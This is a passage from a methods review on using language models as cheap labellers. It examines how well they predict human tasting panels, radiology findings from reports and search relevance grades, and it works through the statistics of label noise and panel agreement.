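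The USDA probes are the best evidence in the paper, even though Claude matched the names. They rank the three models in the same order as the sensory and cuisine probes, with Chem first and Cooc last. So the ranking does not depend on Claude's judgement, although the size of the differences might.

The very large cuisine scores deserve more caution. Claude translated the terms in the Chinese recipes, helped to decide which of them became ingredients, and marked which ingredients signal East Asian cooking. Radzikowski and Chen correctly note that the training itself involves no LLM, but Claude shaped the list of ingredients to train on. One could check the tags against how often each ingredient appears in the Chinese, Russian or Turkish recipe collections.

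The Decoder's *Ask AI what goes with chicken and the answer depends* notes that the vocabulary depends on language models with their own cultural biases, and that the paper's examples of ingredient searches are hand-picked. It also reports that the model weights and datasets, which the paper had described as unreleased, can now be downloaded, so outsiders may be able to try some of this work.

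## Predicting what tasting panels report

A laboratory can measure the sugar in an ingredient, but people have to eat a food to report how it tastes. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from more than 21,000 evaluations by human tasters. It tests how well language models and other systems predict those evaluations, which come from NECTAR, a programme that runs large tastings of plant-based foods. No language model supplied any of the ratings, so a system can't score well merely by sharing a labelling model's mistakes.

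About 4,900 ordinary consumers tasted 121 plant-based meats and 94 dairy-free products in 24 categories, from burgers to ice cream. Each product received about 100 ratings. One question was how similar the product is to the animal food it imitates, and Thomas and colleagues ranked the products in each category by the average answer. For each of the 935 pairs of products from the same category, a model predicts which one the panel found more similar to the animal version on average. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the model predicts correctly, and random guessing gives 0.5.

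### How much tasters agree

The tasters agreed with each other very little. Thomas and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does but can handle many raters, ordered scales and missing ratings (each person tasted only some of the products in a category):

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same product, and D_e is the disagreement we would expect if someone shuffled the ratings among the products. On an ordered scale, ratings further apart count as a larger disagreement. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The panel's alpha was 0.077, so ratings of the same product disagreed only about 8% less than shuffled ratings would.

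Yet the panel's average ranking is quite stable, with a split-half reliability of 0.825. Researchers measure split-half reliability by randomly dividing the tasters into two groups, averaging the ratings within each group and comparing the two sets of averages, usually with a correlation.

Individual tasters can often disagree even when a large panel's majority verdict is dependable. Suppose that 65% of consumers find burger A more like beef than burger B, and 35% find the opposite. Two people picked at random will agree 0.65² + 0.35² = 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if they chose by coin toss. But as the panel grows, its majority becomes more likely to choose A.

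| Tasters on the panel | Chance that the majority picks A | Chance that two such panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 72% | 60% |
| 5 | 76% | 64% |
| 25 | 94% | 89% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% |

NECTAR's tasters were much like those in the example. Two of them put a pair in the same order 54.7% of the time, and the median panellist agreed with the average of the others on 65.0% of pairs. Panels of three and five reached 68.5% and 72.5%, a little below the example, presumably because opinion on some real pairs is more evenly split.

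The Spearman–Brown formula does the same for ratings. If one taster has reliability r, the average of k tasters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With an alpha of 0.077 as r and 50 tasters, about half the panel for one product, the formula gives 0.81. This is close to the split-half reliability of 0.825, so the two figures are consistent.

### How close the models come

The best single model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced the taste labels in *Epicure*. It scored 0.654 on the 935 pairs, using each product's ingredient list and photograph. An open model, Qwen 3.5, scored 0.630. Thomas and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry statistical model on the panel's verdicts about other products, and it scored 0.610. Combining this model with Gemini gave the best result, 0.683.

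Half of the combination that scored 0.683 was trained on the panel's data, so the score isn't that of an LLM alone. It also depends a good deal on milk, the largest category, with 153 of the 935 pairs. The combination got about 27 more pairs right than Gemini, and about 20 of those were milk pairs. If every category counts equally, the combination scores 0.641 and Gemini 0.633.

Gemini's 0.654 may also slightly overstate its performance. It was the highest score from seven combinations of inputs, and adding the nutrition facts lowered it to 0.625. A later rerun of the best combination scored 0.639. All of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

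Comparing the models with people requires more care, because panellists can rank only the products they have tasted. The scores below therefore cover only pairs in which the panellist had tasted both products.

| Compared with the panel average | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Median panellist | 0.650 |
| Gemini combined with the trained model | 0.661 |
| Panel of 3 | 0.685 |
| Panel of 5 | 0.725 |

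The combined system's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.604 to 0.716, so the system could be somewhat worse than the median panellist or better than a panel of three. The median panellist is also not a demanding standard, since a quarter of the panellists scored 0.50 or lower.

A model can be as accurate as one panellist without being as accurate as the whole panel. With 20 pairs like the burgers above, each taster sides with the majority on about 13, but which 13 varies from taster to taster, so the combined vote of 100 tasters will nearly always get all 20 right. A model that gets 13 right has the same score as one taster, but if it makes the same seven mistakes on every run, combining 100 runs will still get only 13 right.

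Gemini probably falls between these cases. About 29% of its choices changed between runs, even at temperature 0, so some of its error is random, and averaging over runs could reduce that part.

Thomas and colleagues treat 0.825 as the approximate reliability ceiling, the highest score a system can be expected to reach given the noise in the panel.

The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because 0.825 compares two half-panels, which are each noisier than the full panel. If 0.825 is the plain correlation between the halves, the full panel's reliability is 0.90 by the Spearman–Brown formula. A predictor that matched the true averages exactly would then have a correlation of 0.95, the square root of 0.90, with the panel's averages. If the scores are normally distributed, it would put about 90% of pairs in the same order as the panel. For comparison, the combined system's rank correlation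 with the panel was 0.42 and Gemini's was 0.37.

If someone used Gemini's choices as the reference standard for another model, the panel's own ranking would score only 0.654 against them.

Rough predictions can still help decide which recipes a panel should taste. Thomas and colleagues calculate that keeping only the top 5% of candidate burgers could raise their average similarity to beef by 32%. But this assumes a correlation of 0.81 between the predictions and the panel's results, which is among the highest of the 24 categories. For nuggets the correlation was −0.28, so a shortlist would probably have been worse than a random selection.

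### Whether Gemini recognised the products

Gemini could also do well by recognising a product and recalling its reputation. NECTAR publishes the winners of its tastings, and many of the products have been on sale for some time. The ingredient lists contained no brand names and the photographs showed plated food, but an unusual list of ingredients can still identify a product. Thomas and colleagues describe several checks for this in an appendix.

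They searched Gemini's written reasoning and found that it identified a specific product in 12.5% of pairs and referred to a product's reputation in 2.4%. Gemini was 4.2 percentage points more accurate where it identified a product, a difference well within chance. They also compared Gemini with the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot recognise products. Gemini's lead was 2.6 points on the recognised pairs and 5.2 points on the rest, the opposite of what would be expected if recognition were helping it. But there were only 116 recognised pairs, and the confidence interval still includes an advantage of up to about 11 points on them.

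In another check, they told Gemini to reason only from composition and appearance. Brand mentions fell from 10.8% to 1.7% of pairs, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.639 to 0.634.

The dates rule out one kind of leak for Gemini, which can't have learned either list of NECTAR winners in training. Its documented training cut-off is January 2025, and NECTAR announced the meat winners in March 2025 and the dairy winners in March 2026, a month after Gemini's release. Qwen was also released in February 2026, so it can't have learned the dairy winners in training, but it could have learned the meat winners.

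Gemini may still have used knowledge that it didn't write down. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer, and that a product's earlier reputation may reflect how it really tastes. Reputation would be legitimate evidence about a product already on sale, but developers would want to screen recipes that nobody has cooked, which have no reputation. NECTAR expects to finish testing 134 more products by the end of 2026, and researchers will then be able to test the models on ratings that did not exist when the models were trained.

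### From molecules to whole foods

Thomas and colleagues tried to predict taste from chemistry instead, using three models that classify single molecules as sweet, bitter, sour, umami or undefined. They looked up the compounds in each product's ingredients, converted them into numbers with each model in turn, and gave those numbers to the food-ranking models.

| Molecular model | Accuracy on molecules | Food ranking, Bradley–Terry alone | Food ranking, combined with Gemini |
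|---|---|---|---|
| FART | 0.894 | 0.610 | 0.683 |
| Graph neural network | 0.904 | 0.617 | 0.673 |
| ChemBERTa-2 | 0.842 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

The model that classified molecules least accurately gave the highest food-ranking scores, though the differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. Higher accuracy on molecules evidently didn't help much with foods. The molecular test is also easier than it looks, because 65% of its molecules are sweet. Only six of the 2,254 are umami, a taste that matters a great deal in meat.

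Some of the loss probably occurs in going from molecules to foods. The calculation uses only the three main ingredients of each product, and a list of compounds gives little information about texture. Similarly, a model that labels single ingredients accurately may not be able to judge a finished burger.

### Consumer panels and trained panels

NECTAR's panelists are consumers who report how similar to meat or dairy they find a product. Much of their disagreement may be real differences in taste rather than error. Consumer panels can also measure liking. *Can AI Predict Deliciousness*, an article from the Institute of Food Technologists, reports that 30% of NECTAR's omnivores liked the plant-based meats, compared with 68% for the animal products.

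Researchers use a trained descriptive panel to identify a food's tastes, smells and textures and measure how strong each one is. As *Sensorial Perception of Astringency* explains, they select people for their sensitivity and other traits, then train them to use a common vocabulary and scale. In *Sodium Replacement with KCl and MSG*, eight panellists with more than 40 hours of training tasted standard solutions of salt, quinine and other substances. They agreed that a "slight" taste should score 30 on a 100-point line, a "definite" one 60 and a "pronounced" one 90.

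Trained tasting panels can be small. *Development of a Model System for Tasting Grain Varieties* used six people, each with 120 hours of training, and cites evidence that small, highly trained panels distinguish samples better than larger, less trained ones. Six ordinary consumers would be far too few to estimate what the public likes. A trained panel can establish that one soup is saltier than another, but not whether customers will prefer it.

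Both kinds of panel take time and money. Thomas and colleagues cite a price of $2,100 for a 20-person university panel and $18,000 to $85,000 for outsourced consumer tests. A developer might therefore prefer to ask a model, but its answers may be biased in ways that depend on the question. In *The Potential Use of ChatGPT as a Sensory Evaluator of Chocolate Brownies*, ChatGPT gave mostly positive descriptions of imaginary brownies, even ones containing worm meal or fish oil. The study suggests that writing about food tends to be favourable, but it had no human panel for comparison. TasteBench avoids part of this problem by making the model choose between two products, because praising everything equally doesn't change a ranking.

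### Taste rankings against a trained panel

The labels in *Epicure* concern the strength of basic tastes, so the right check on them is a trained panel. Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert (2023) compared language models with such a panel in *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*. After 55 hours of training, twelve experienced assessors spent eight months rating 590 foods for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, umami and fattiness. The researchers ranked the same foods by how likely GPT-3 was to continue a phrase such as "apple tastes" with "sweet".

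GPT-3 is a very old model, and it made some strange mistakes. The panel ranked a cracker with Nutella fifth for sweetness, but GPT-3 ranked it 324th. The panel ranked cooked green cabbage 512th, and GPT-3 ranked it 49th.

Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025), in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, tested newer models on the same panel data. Their best model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, converts the name of a food and a phrase such as "a very sweet food" into vectors and scores the food by how well the two vectors match. The researchers had fine-tuned it on other data, including ratings of rocks and music, but not on this panel's ratings.

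| Property | GPT-3, rank correlation with the panel | Llama 3, pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Salty | 0.63 | 79% |
| Sweet | 0.55 | 78% |
| Fatty | 0.52 | 75% |
| Umami | 0.57 | 73% |
| Sour | 0.33 | 70% |
| Bitter | 0.27 | 61% |

The columns use different measures, so they don't show how much the models improved, but sour and bitter rank last in both. This may be because people rarely mention a food's bitterness unless it is very bitter. Another possible reason is that many everyday foods hardly differ in bitterness, which would make them hard for any model to rank.

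For sweetness, Llama's scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.75 with the panel's ratings. Its scores were more accurate for very sweet and clearly unsweet foods than for those in between. For example, it scored coffee with sugar much too high and cola too low. GPT-4.1, asked directly to compare foods, did slightly worse than Llama on average across the six properties.

This matters for the *Epicure* results because sour and bitter were also the tastes for which FlavorGraph failed to match Gemini's graded labels. Radzikowski and Chen looked for the cause in FlavorGraph, but inaccurate labels could have contributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro is much newer than the models in the table and may well be better at rating bitterness. An inexpensive test would be to give it the *Epicure* prompt for these 590 foods and compare its answers with the panel's.

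### Descriptions of smell

Smell is harder to check, since there is no short list of basic smells. *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores* (Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 1985 in which more than 100 panel members judged how well each of 146 descriptors fitted a set of odorants. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the names of two odorants at a time and asked how similar they smell. Across 12,720 pairs, its answers correlated at 0.33 with similarities calculated from the panel's ratings.

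The correlation seems too low to support Harada and colleagues' conclusion that models like this can produce desirable odour maps, at least detailed ones. They also point out that the model's map of essential oils puts lemon near grapefruit and sandalwood near cedarwood. Any model trained on text about citrus and woody scents could do this, so it is little evidence of how well the model makes finer distinctions.

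Models seem to rely heavily on the names of compounds. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) put 1,010 questions about smell to 21 model configurations, once with compounds' names and once with a notation for their molecular structure. The best configuration got 64.4% right overall. Models scored about 7 percentage points higher on average with names than with structures, which suggests that they mostly recall what people have written about a compound. A smell label for a little-known compound is therefore likely to be worse than one for vanilla.

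Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, used Llama 3.1 in place of a human panel. They asked it to describe the smell of about 1,200 foods and drinks from their names, then tried to predict how similar the descriptions of two foods would be from the molecules in each. The predictor uses chemical composition rather than recipes or other writing, so it is a more independent check on the labeller than FlavorGraph was.

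An untrained measure of how many molecules two foods share had a correlation of 0.29 with the similarity of Llama's descriptions of them. This is modest evidence that the descriptions reflect something real. After training on those descriptions, the predictor reached 0.55 on foods it had not seen. The higher figure is weaker evidence about smell, because a predictor trained on Llama's descriptions can learn Llama's mistakes. If Llama described every fruit as sweet-smelling, the predictor could learn to associate the molecules common in fruit with sweetness, and its score would rise.

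Pashakhanloo and Murthy ran two useful checks. They prompted Llama about other senses and found that composition predicted those descriptions less well than the ones about smell and taste. They also found that the predictor's arrangement of single molecules partly matched human odour annotations, although it had not been trained on them. Neither check involved people smelling the foods. Even a small panel rating the similarity of a few hundred pairs of foods would show whether Llama's descriptions are good enough to replace a human panel.

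## Labels taken from radiology reports

Radiologists write a short report on each X-ray or scan they read, recording what they found and what they looked for but did not find. Developers of image-reading software can turn these reports into a cheap reference standard. An LLM reads each report and marks every finding on a list as present or absent, and the developers score the software, which sees only the image, against those marks. Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment* describes a large radiology group that uses this method to validate and monitor image tools.

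This is an easier job for a labeller than rating sweetness. Gemini had to rely on what it had learned about ingredients in general, whereas a report labeller has an expert's description of the particular patient. But the label is still three steps away from the disease:

disease → image → report → label

A disease may not show on the image, the radiologist may miss or misread what does show, and the labeller may misread the report. Each of the usual checks covers a different part of the process from disease to label.

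| Check | What it tests | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Someone rereads the report | Report → label | The radiologist's mistakes, and disease that the image doesn't show |
| A panel reads the image | Image → report → label | Disease that the image doesn't show |
| Biopsy, surgery or a follow-up scan | The whole chain | Errors about patients who never had the procedure |

### How well LLMs read the reports

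Current models read radiology reports well. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 18 findings in 24,434 chest CT reports from CT-RATE, a public dataset that already had labels derived from the same reports. Radiologists also labeled the text of 100 randomly chosen reports. Averaged over the 18 findings, GPT-5.4's kappa with the radiologists was 0.940, compared with 0.923 for the existing labels. A majority vote of GPT-5.4 and two other models reached 0.951. With only 100 reports, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

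GPT-5.4 and the existing labels agreed on 96.4% of all marks, but on only 79.4% for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), which accounts for nearly a third of all the disagreements. Radiologists often mention small lymph nodes that are not enlarged, and some of the existing labels seem to have counted any mention as lymphadenopathy. Negated phrases and the abbreviation "LAP" also caused disagreements. When radiologists reviewed a sample of the disagreements over lymphadenopathy, they agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 cases, compared with 72 of 97 for the other findings. The paper does not report whether the reviewers knew which label came from GPT-5.4. A review of disagreements would also miss reports that both sets of labels got wrong in the same way.

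Older labelling programs, which search the text for words and apply hand-written rules, were well known for mishandling negation. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show that one such program labelled a report as pneumonia even though it ended "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". *PromptRad* (2026) gives similar examples from another program, including a failure to recognise "R/O" ("rule out"). LLMs seem to handle such phrases much better, though they still make mistakes.

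Label accuracy also varies with the finding and the hospital. Klenske (2025) describes a test covering five diagnoses, with 500 reports from each of six centres. The researchers concluded that LLMs can label reports reliably. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), apparently describing the same work, adds that the models did worse on pneumonia than on fractures or liver metastases, and that a centre's lower scores were often due to more varied report structure. Pneumonia may be harder partly because radiologists often mention it as one possibility among several.

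Researchers have to decide how to label such hedged findings. Yamagishi and colleagues told the models to count possible and suspected findings as present, and findings that the report doesn't mention as absent. Under that rule "possible pneumonia" becomes a positive label, and a second person applying the rule to the report will choose the same label, even if the patient turns out to have no pneumonia.

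### Rare findings

A labeller that is right 95% of the time can still produce a very misleading score. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*) examined this by simulating 10,000 patients at various levels of prevalence, the share who have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom a test marks positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test marks negative. The researchers varied both measures between 90% and 100% for the labeller and the image-reading system, and ran 5,000 random trials for each combination.

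They found that when a condition is rare, a small loss of specificity in the labeller makes the image-reading system's sensitivity look far too low. When a condition is common, the labeller's missed cases make the system's specificity look too low. At 10% prevalence, for example, a perfect system appeared to have a sensitivity of about 53%. The abstract gives the labeller's specificity in this example as 95%, but that would produce an apparent sensitivity of 69%, and a specificity of 90% would produce 53%.

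The effect is larger at 2% prevalence. Take 10,000 patients and a labeller with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

- Of the 200 patients with the condition, the labeller marks 190 positive and misses 10.
- Of the 9,800 without it, the labeller wrongly marks 490 positive.

That makes 680 positive labels, of which only 190, or 28%, are correct. A perfect image-reading system would flag exactly the 200 patients who have the condition, so it would match 190 of the 680 positive labels and appear to have a sensitivity of 28%. Anyone who trusted the labels would conclude that it misses almost three quarters of cases.

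In general, if π is the prevalence and the labeller has sensitivity s and specificity c, a perfect system's apparent sensitivity is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

The table below uses a labeller sensitivity of 95%.

| Prevalence | Labeller specificity 95% | Labeller specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% |
| 2% | 28% | 66% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% |

At 2% prevalence, raising the labeller's sensitivity to 100% would raise the apparent sensitivity only from 28% to 29%, because almost all of the shortfall comes from healthy patients with positive labels.

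Misread negations matter a lot when a finding is rare. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 patients have a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and that radiologists' reports explicitly rule it out for 80% of the others. If the labeller misreads 1% of those statements as positive, it creates about 78 false positives. If it also labels 190 of the 200 true cases correctly, a perfect system would match only 190 of the 268 positive labels, so its apparent sensitivity would be 71%.

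In their 2025 preprint, Chavoshi and colleagues simulated a labeller using a pair of error rates and no text, so they did not test how LLMs handle negation. The newsletter AI-Rx wrongly credits them with showing that LLMs mistake "no features of malignancy" for malignancy.

A check of 100 random reports is too small to rule out this problem. For a finding with 2% prevalence, about 98 of those reports will be negative. Even if the labeller gets all 98 right, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and at that rate about 60% of its positive labels would be wrong. An average kappa of 0.940 is therefore reassuring for common findings but much weaker evidence of accuracy for rare ones.

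Filtering the reports first can help. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* describes using a keyword search to find brain MRI reports that might contain each of 52 diagnoses, then labelling those reports with GPT-4. In the example above, if a search kept all 200 true cases and only 800 of the other reports, the same labeller would produce 190 correct positives and 40 false ones, so 83% of its positive labels would be correct. The real gain is probably smaller, because many of the remaining negative reports would mention the condition only as absent, and those are the hardest negatives to label.

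### Systems that share the labeller's errors

Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that label errors systematically lower the scores of image-reading systems. Their conclusion depends on the assumption, which they acknowledge, that the labeller and the system make mistakes independently. If the two make the same mistakes, the scores can be too high.

A flawed system might find 160 of the 200 patients with the condition and raise 245 false alarms, all on patients whom the labeller also wrongly marked positive. If its correct detections are independent of the labeller's, 152 of those 160 patients have positive labels. The system then matches 152 + 245 = 397 of the 680 positive labels, for an apparent sensitivity of 58%.

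| System | Cases found, of 200 | False alarms | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 28% |
| Flawed, errors independent of the labeller's | 160 | 245 | 24% |
| Flawed, false alarms shared with the labeller | 160 | 245 | 58% |
| Exact copy of the labeller | 190 | 490 | 100% |

The two flawed systems are equally accurate, but the one that shares its false alarms with the labeller scores more than twice as high as the other, and twice as high as the perfect system. It would still outscore the perfect system if it shared only 39 of its false alarms. Apparent specificity doesn't reveal the problem, since it is 99.9% for both this system and the perfect one.

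Shared errors also matter for more common conditions. At 30% prevalence, with a labeller that has 90% sensitivity and specificity, a perfect system appears to have a sensitivity of 79%. A system with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% could appear to have a sensitivity of 91% under Chavoshi and colleagues' best-case formula, which assumes that the system's errors overlap with the labeller's as much as possible.

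Software that sees only images could share mistakes made in reading text, most likely by being trained on labels that contain them. For example, in *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models*, GPT-4o labelled the reports, and the researchers trained image models on those labels, then tested them on another part of the same labelled data. One radiologist checked 210 of the reports.

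A model trained this way can learn any visible feature that tends to accompany the labeller's mistakes. For instance, radiologists may write "no residual pneumothorax" about patients who have a chest drain. If the labeller marked those reports positive, the image model could learn to flag drains, and those flags would count as correct against the test labels. Rafferty and Rajan warn that image models already use tubes and drains as shortcuts to a diagnosis. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning* cautions that testing on noisy labels can hide the harm done by noisy training labels. A model can't learn misreadings that are unrelated to the image, so models probably seldom share the labeller's errors as completely as in the table.

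For a rare finding, a fairly easy remedy is to have someone reread every report with a positive label, which in the example means 680 reports out of 10,000. If the rereading removes all 490 false positives, the perfect system's apparent sensitivity rises to 100%, and that of the system with shared false alarms becomes its true sensitivity of 80% (152 out of 190). For common findings, rereading would take too long, but researchers can estimate the labeller's error rates from a sample and use them to correct the score.

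### Panels that read the images

Somebody has to look at the images again to find what the original radiologist got wrong, because rereading the report can't reveal it. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites error rates as high as 15% to 20% in reports written under heavy workloads, though only a small share of those errors put patients at risk.

Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, had 17 chest radiologists check labels taken from X-ray reports against the X-rays themselves. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from the reports, and a smaller model, Phi-4-Reasoning, sorted them into 12 labels. For each of 1,000 X-rays, three radiologists looked at the image and the suggested labels, without seeing the report, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree".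 In 619 cases, fewer than two of the three chose "Agree All".

That figure is not the labeller's error rate. It includes "Agree Mostly", because the radiologists did not use the two lower options consistently. The researchers had also picked many X-rays with several findings, where one doubtful finding is enough to prevent full agreement. Some of the disagreement must come from the original reports, written by radiologists who may have known the patient's history or seen earlier scans. In an audit by Rafferty and Rajan, two radiologists disagreed with 58 and 49 of 120 labels that a rule-based program had given to chest X-rays. The report text mostly supported the radiologists, so most of those errors arose when the program turned the reports into labels.

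The radiologists in Wei and colleagues' study also disagreed with each other. Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.622 between individual radiologists and the majority vote, and call this substantial agreement. But each radiologist's own vote counts toward the majority, which inflates the kappa. Three people tossing coins would each match the majority of the three 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. By a rough calculation, 0.622 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.25 between two radiologists.

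Wei and colleagues chose the 200 X-rays in their final benchmark from the 381 on which at least two radiologists fully accepted the suggested labels. This probably removed many bad labels, but it also excluded every X-ray for which the panel rejected the LLMs' answer, so the benchmark may favour systems that resemble those LLMs. Because every X-ray in it has at least one finding, the benchmark can't measure how often a system raises false alarms on normal X-rays.

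### How a panel reaches its verdict

Medical panels usually combine some of three procedures. In independent reading, each expert answers without seeing the others' answers. A majority vote then turns the answers into one label. In adjudication, the panel settles disagreements by discussion or by letting another, often more senior, expert decide.

These procedures can produce labels that look equally unanimous but differ greatly in quality. Suppose two radiologists each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 81% of the images, both are wrong on 1%, and they disagree on the other 18%. If they discuss those cases and the junior one always gives way, they agree on every image, but accuracy stays at 90%. If a third radiologist of the same ability instead reads the disputed images independently and casts the deciding vote, accuracy rises to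 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 97.2%.

Discussion can produce better labels than deference, because one radiologist may point out a faint fracture that the other overlooked. But the purpose of the discussion is to reach agreement, so the radiologists would end up agreeing whether they had originally agreed on 95% of images or 55%. How often they agreed before they talked is the informative figure. Even that figure describes individual readers, and a panel's combined verdict can be much more consistent than any one member's, as with the tasting panels.

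Seeing someone else's answer first has a similar effect. A radiology fellow annotated the CT reports first, then a board-certified radiologist reviewed and finalised the labels, with disputed cases settled by consensus. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but it can't show how often the second radiologist would have chosen the same labels without seeing the first annotations. Wei and colleagues did better by keeping their radiologists blind to each other's answers, but all of them saw the LLMs' suggestions first. If a suggestion led all three to interpret a doubtful shadow as a nodule, their agreement would partly reflect the suggestion.

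### Biopsy and follow-up

Three radiologists can read an image independently and all be wrong, because some diseases don't show up on it or look like something else. Testing whether their reading matches the patient's disease requires evidence from outside the image. *Artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* lists surgical exploration, proof from pathology and occasionally clinical follow-up as sources of ground truth, alongside expert reading of the images. For example, a pathologist can examine biopsy tissue from a lung mass for cancer cells, and a later scan can show whether a nodule has grown.

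However, doctors decide who has these procedures partly on the basis of the radiologists' reports. Suppose 100 patients have lung cancer, the radiologists report a suspicious mass in 80 of them, and only those 80 have a biopsy. A system that finds the same 80 and misses the other 20 will appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. A system that finds all 100 gets the same score, and its 20 extra detections may count as false alarms. Although the biopsies are accurate, the first system and the reference standard both miss the cancers that the radiologists missed.

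Following every patient, including those with normal reports, would reveal many of the missed cancers, but it would take months or years. The results can still be hard to interpret. If a patient with a scan that was read as clear is diagnosed with cancer a year later, the tumour may have been visible on the first scan, present but too small to see, or not there yet. The image-reading system made a mistake only if the tumour was visible.

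## Relevance judgements for search engines

A web page is relevant to a search if it helps the person who searched. Researchers have mostly measured this by paying other people to read pages and grade them. Using LLM labels instead replaces one set of opinions with another, because no test can show whether a page was relevant in the way that a biopsy can show a radiologist was wrong.

In search, unlike with X-ray reports, the labeller and the system being evaluated do the same job, which is to predict which pages are relevant. A developer who finds a good labeller therefore has good reason to build it into the search engine, which would make the evaluation circular. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether this rules out using LLM labels to compare search systems.

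### How TREC scores search systems

Most of the evidence comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The organisers supply a large text collection and a list of queries. Each team submits one or more runs, where a run is a ranked list of passages for every query. The collection is too large to check in full against every query, so the organisers pool the highest-ranked passages from the runs, and human assessors grade those. Passages outside the pool normally count as irrelevant.

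A common scale has four grades. A passage gets 0 if it is unrelated to the query, 1 if it is related but doesn't answer the query, 2 if it contains an answer that is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) turns these grades into a score for a ranking. It adds up the grades, giving less weight to passages further down the list, and divides by the highest total that any ordering could reach:

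DCG = g₁ / log₂ 2 + g₂ / log₂ 3 + g₃ / log₂ 4 + …

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible ordering)

Here g₁ is the grade of the first passage, g₂ the grade of the second, and so on. The formula counts the first grade in full and divides the second by 1.58, the third by 2 and the tenth by 3.46. Suppose a query has three graded passages, and a run ranks them so that their grades are 0, 3 and 2, in that order. Its DCG is 0 + 1.89 + 1 = 2.89. The best order (3, 2, 0) gives 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26, so the run's NDCG is 2.89 / 4.26 = 0.68. Some versions replace each grade with 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which gives top grades more weight. A run's overall score is its average over all the queries.

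To compare two sets of judgements, researchers score every run with each set and check whether the two resulting rankings agree. Kendall's tau does this by going through every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

If there are no ties, the two rankings disagree on the order of a fraction (1 − τ) / 2 of the pairs. They therefore disagree on 10% of pairs when tau is 0.8 and on half when tau is 0.

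### The case for replacing the assessors

Microsoft has used LLM labels to evaluate its search engine Bing since late 2022. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, reproduced its method as an open-source tool. UMBRELA gives OpenAI's GPT-4o a query, a passage and the four grades. The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, then to give a grade. (The assessors' scale doesn't mention trustworthiness, so the two definitions of relevance differ slightly.)

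On five years of TREC data, UMBRELA's grades agreed only moderately with the assessors' grades. Cohen's kappa was 0.31 to 0.37 on the four-grade scale, and 0.42 to 0.50 when the researchers merged the grades into relevant and not relevant. Yet the two sets of grades produced very similar rankings of systems, with a tau of 0.87 to 0.94.

These results are compatible because many labelling mistakes don't affect how the systems rank. A labeller that is equally lenient with every system raises all the scores without changing their order. Mistakes unrelated to which system found the passage mostly cancel out over dozens of queries. Only mistakes that favour some systems over others change the order.

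Some of the disagreements were also the assessors' fault. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave a passage about the Thai flag the top grade of 3, and UMBRELA gave it 0. Upadhyay and colleagues reasonably side with the model. But they found this example among passages with that same pair of grades, so it shows that assessors make mistakes, but not that the model makes fewer.

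The larger test used the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from passages that a search system has found. In the retrieval part, each system had to return 100 passages for each of 301 queries, and assessors judged the passages for 27 of those queries by hand. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared UMBRELA's ranking of the roughly 75 systems with the assessors' ranking and found a tau of 0.89. The queries were new, so GPT-4o could not have seen the assessors' grades in training, though it had probably seen many of the passages.

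Agreement was much weaker on individual queries, with a tau of 0.553, which means that about 22% of pairs were ordered differently. As with the tasting panels, unreliable individual judgements can still produce reliable averages.

Upadhyay and colleagues also tried two procedures that combined UMBRELA with human judges. In one, people judged only the passages that UMBRELA had not graded 0. In the other, they also saw UMBRELA's grade before giving their own. Neither brought the ranking of runs closer to the fully manual one, and the researchers concluded that UMBRELA's judgements "can replace fully manual judgments" for scoring runs.

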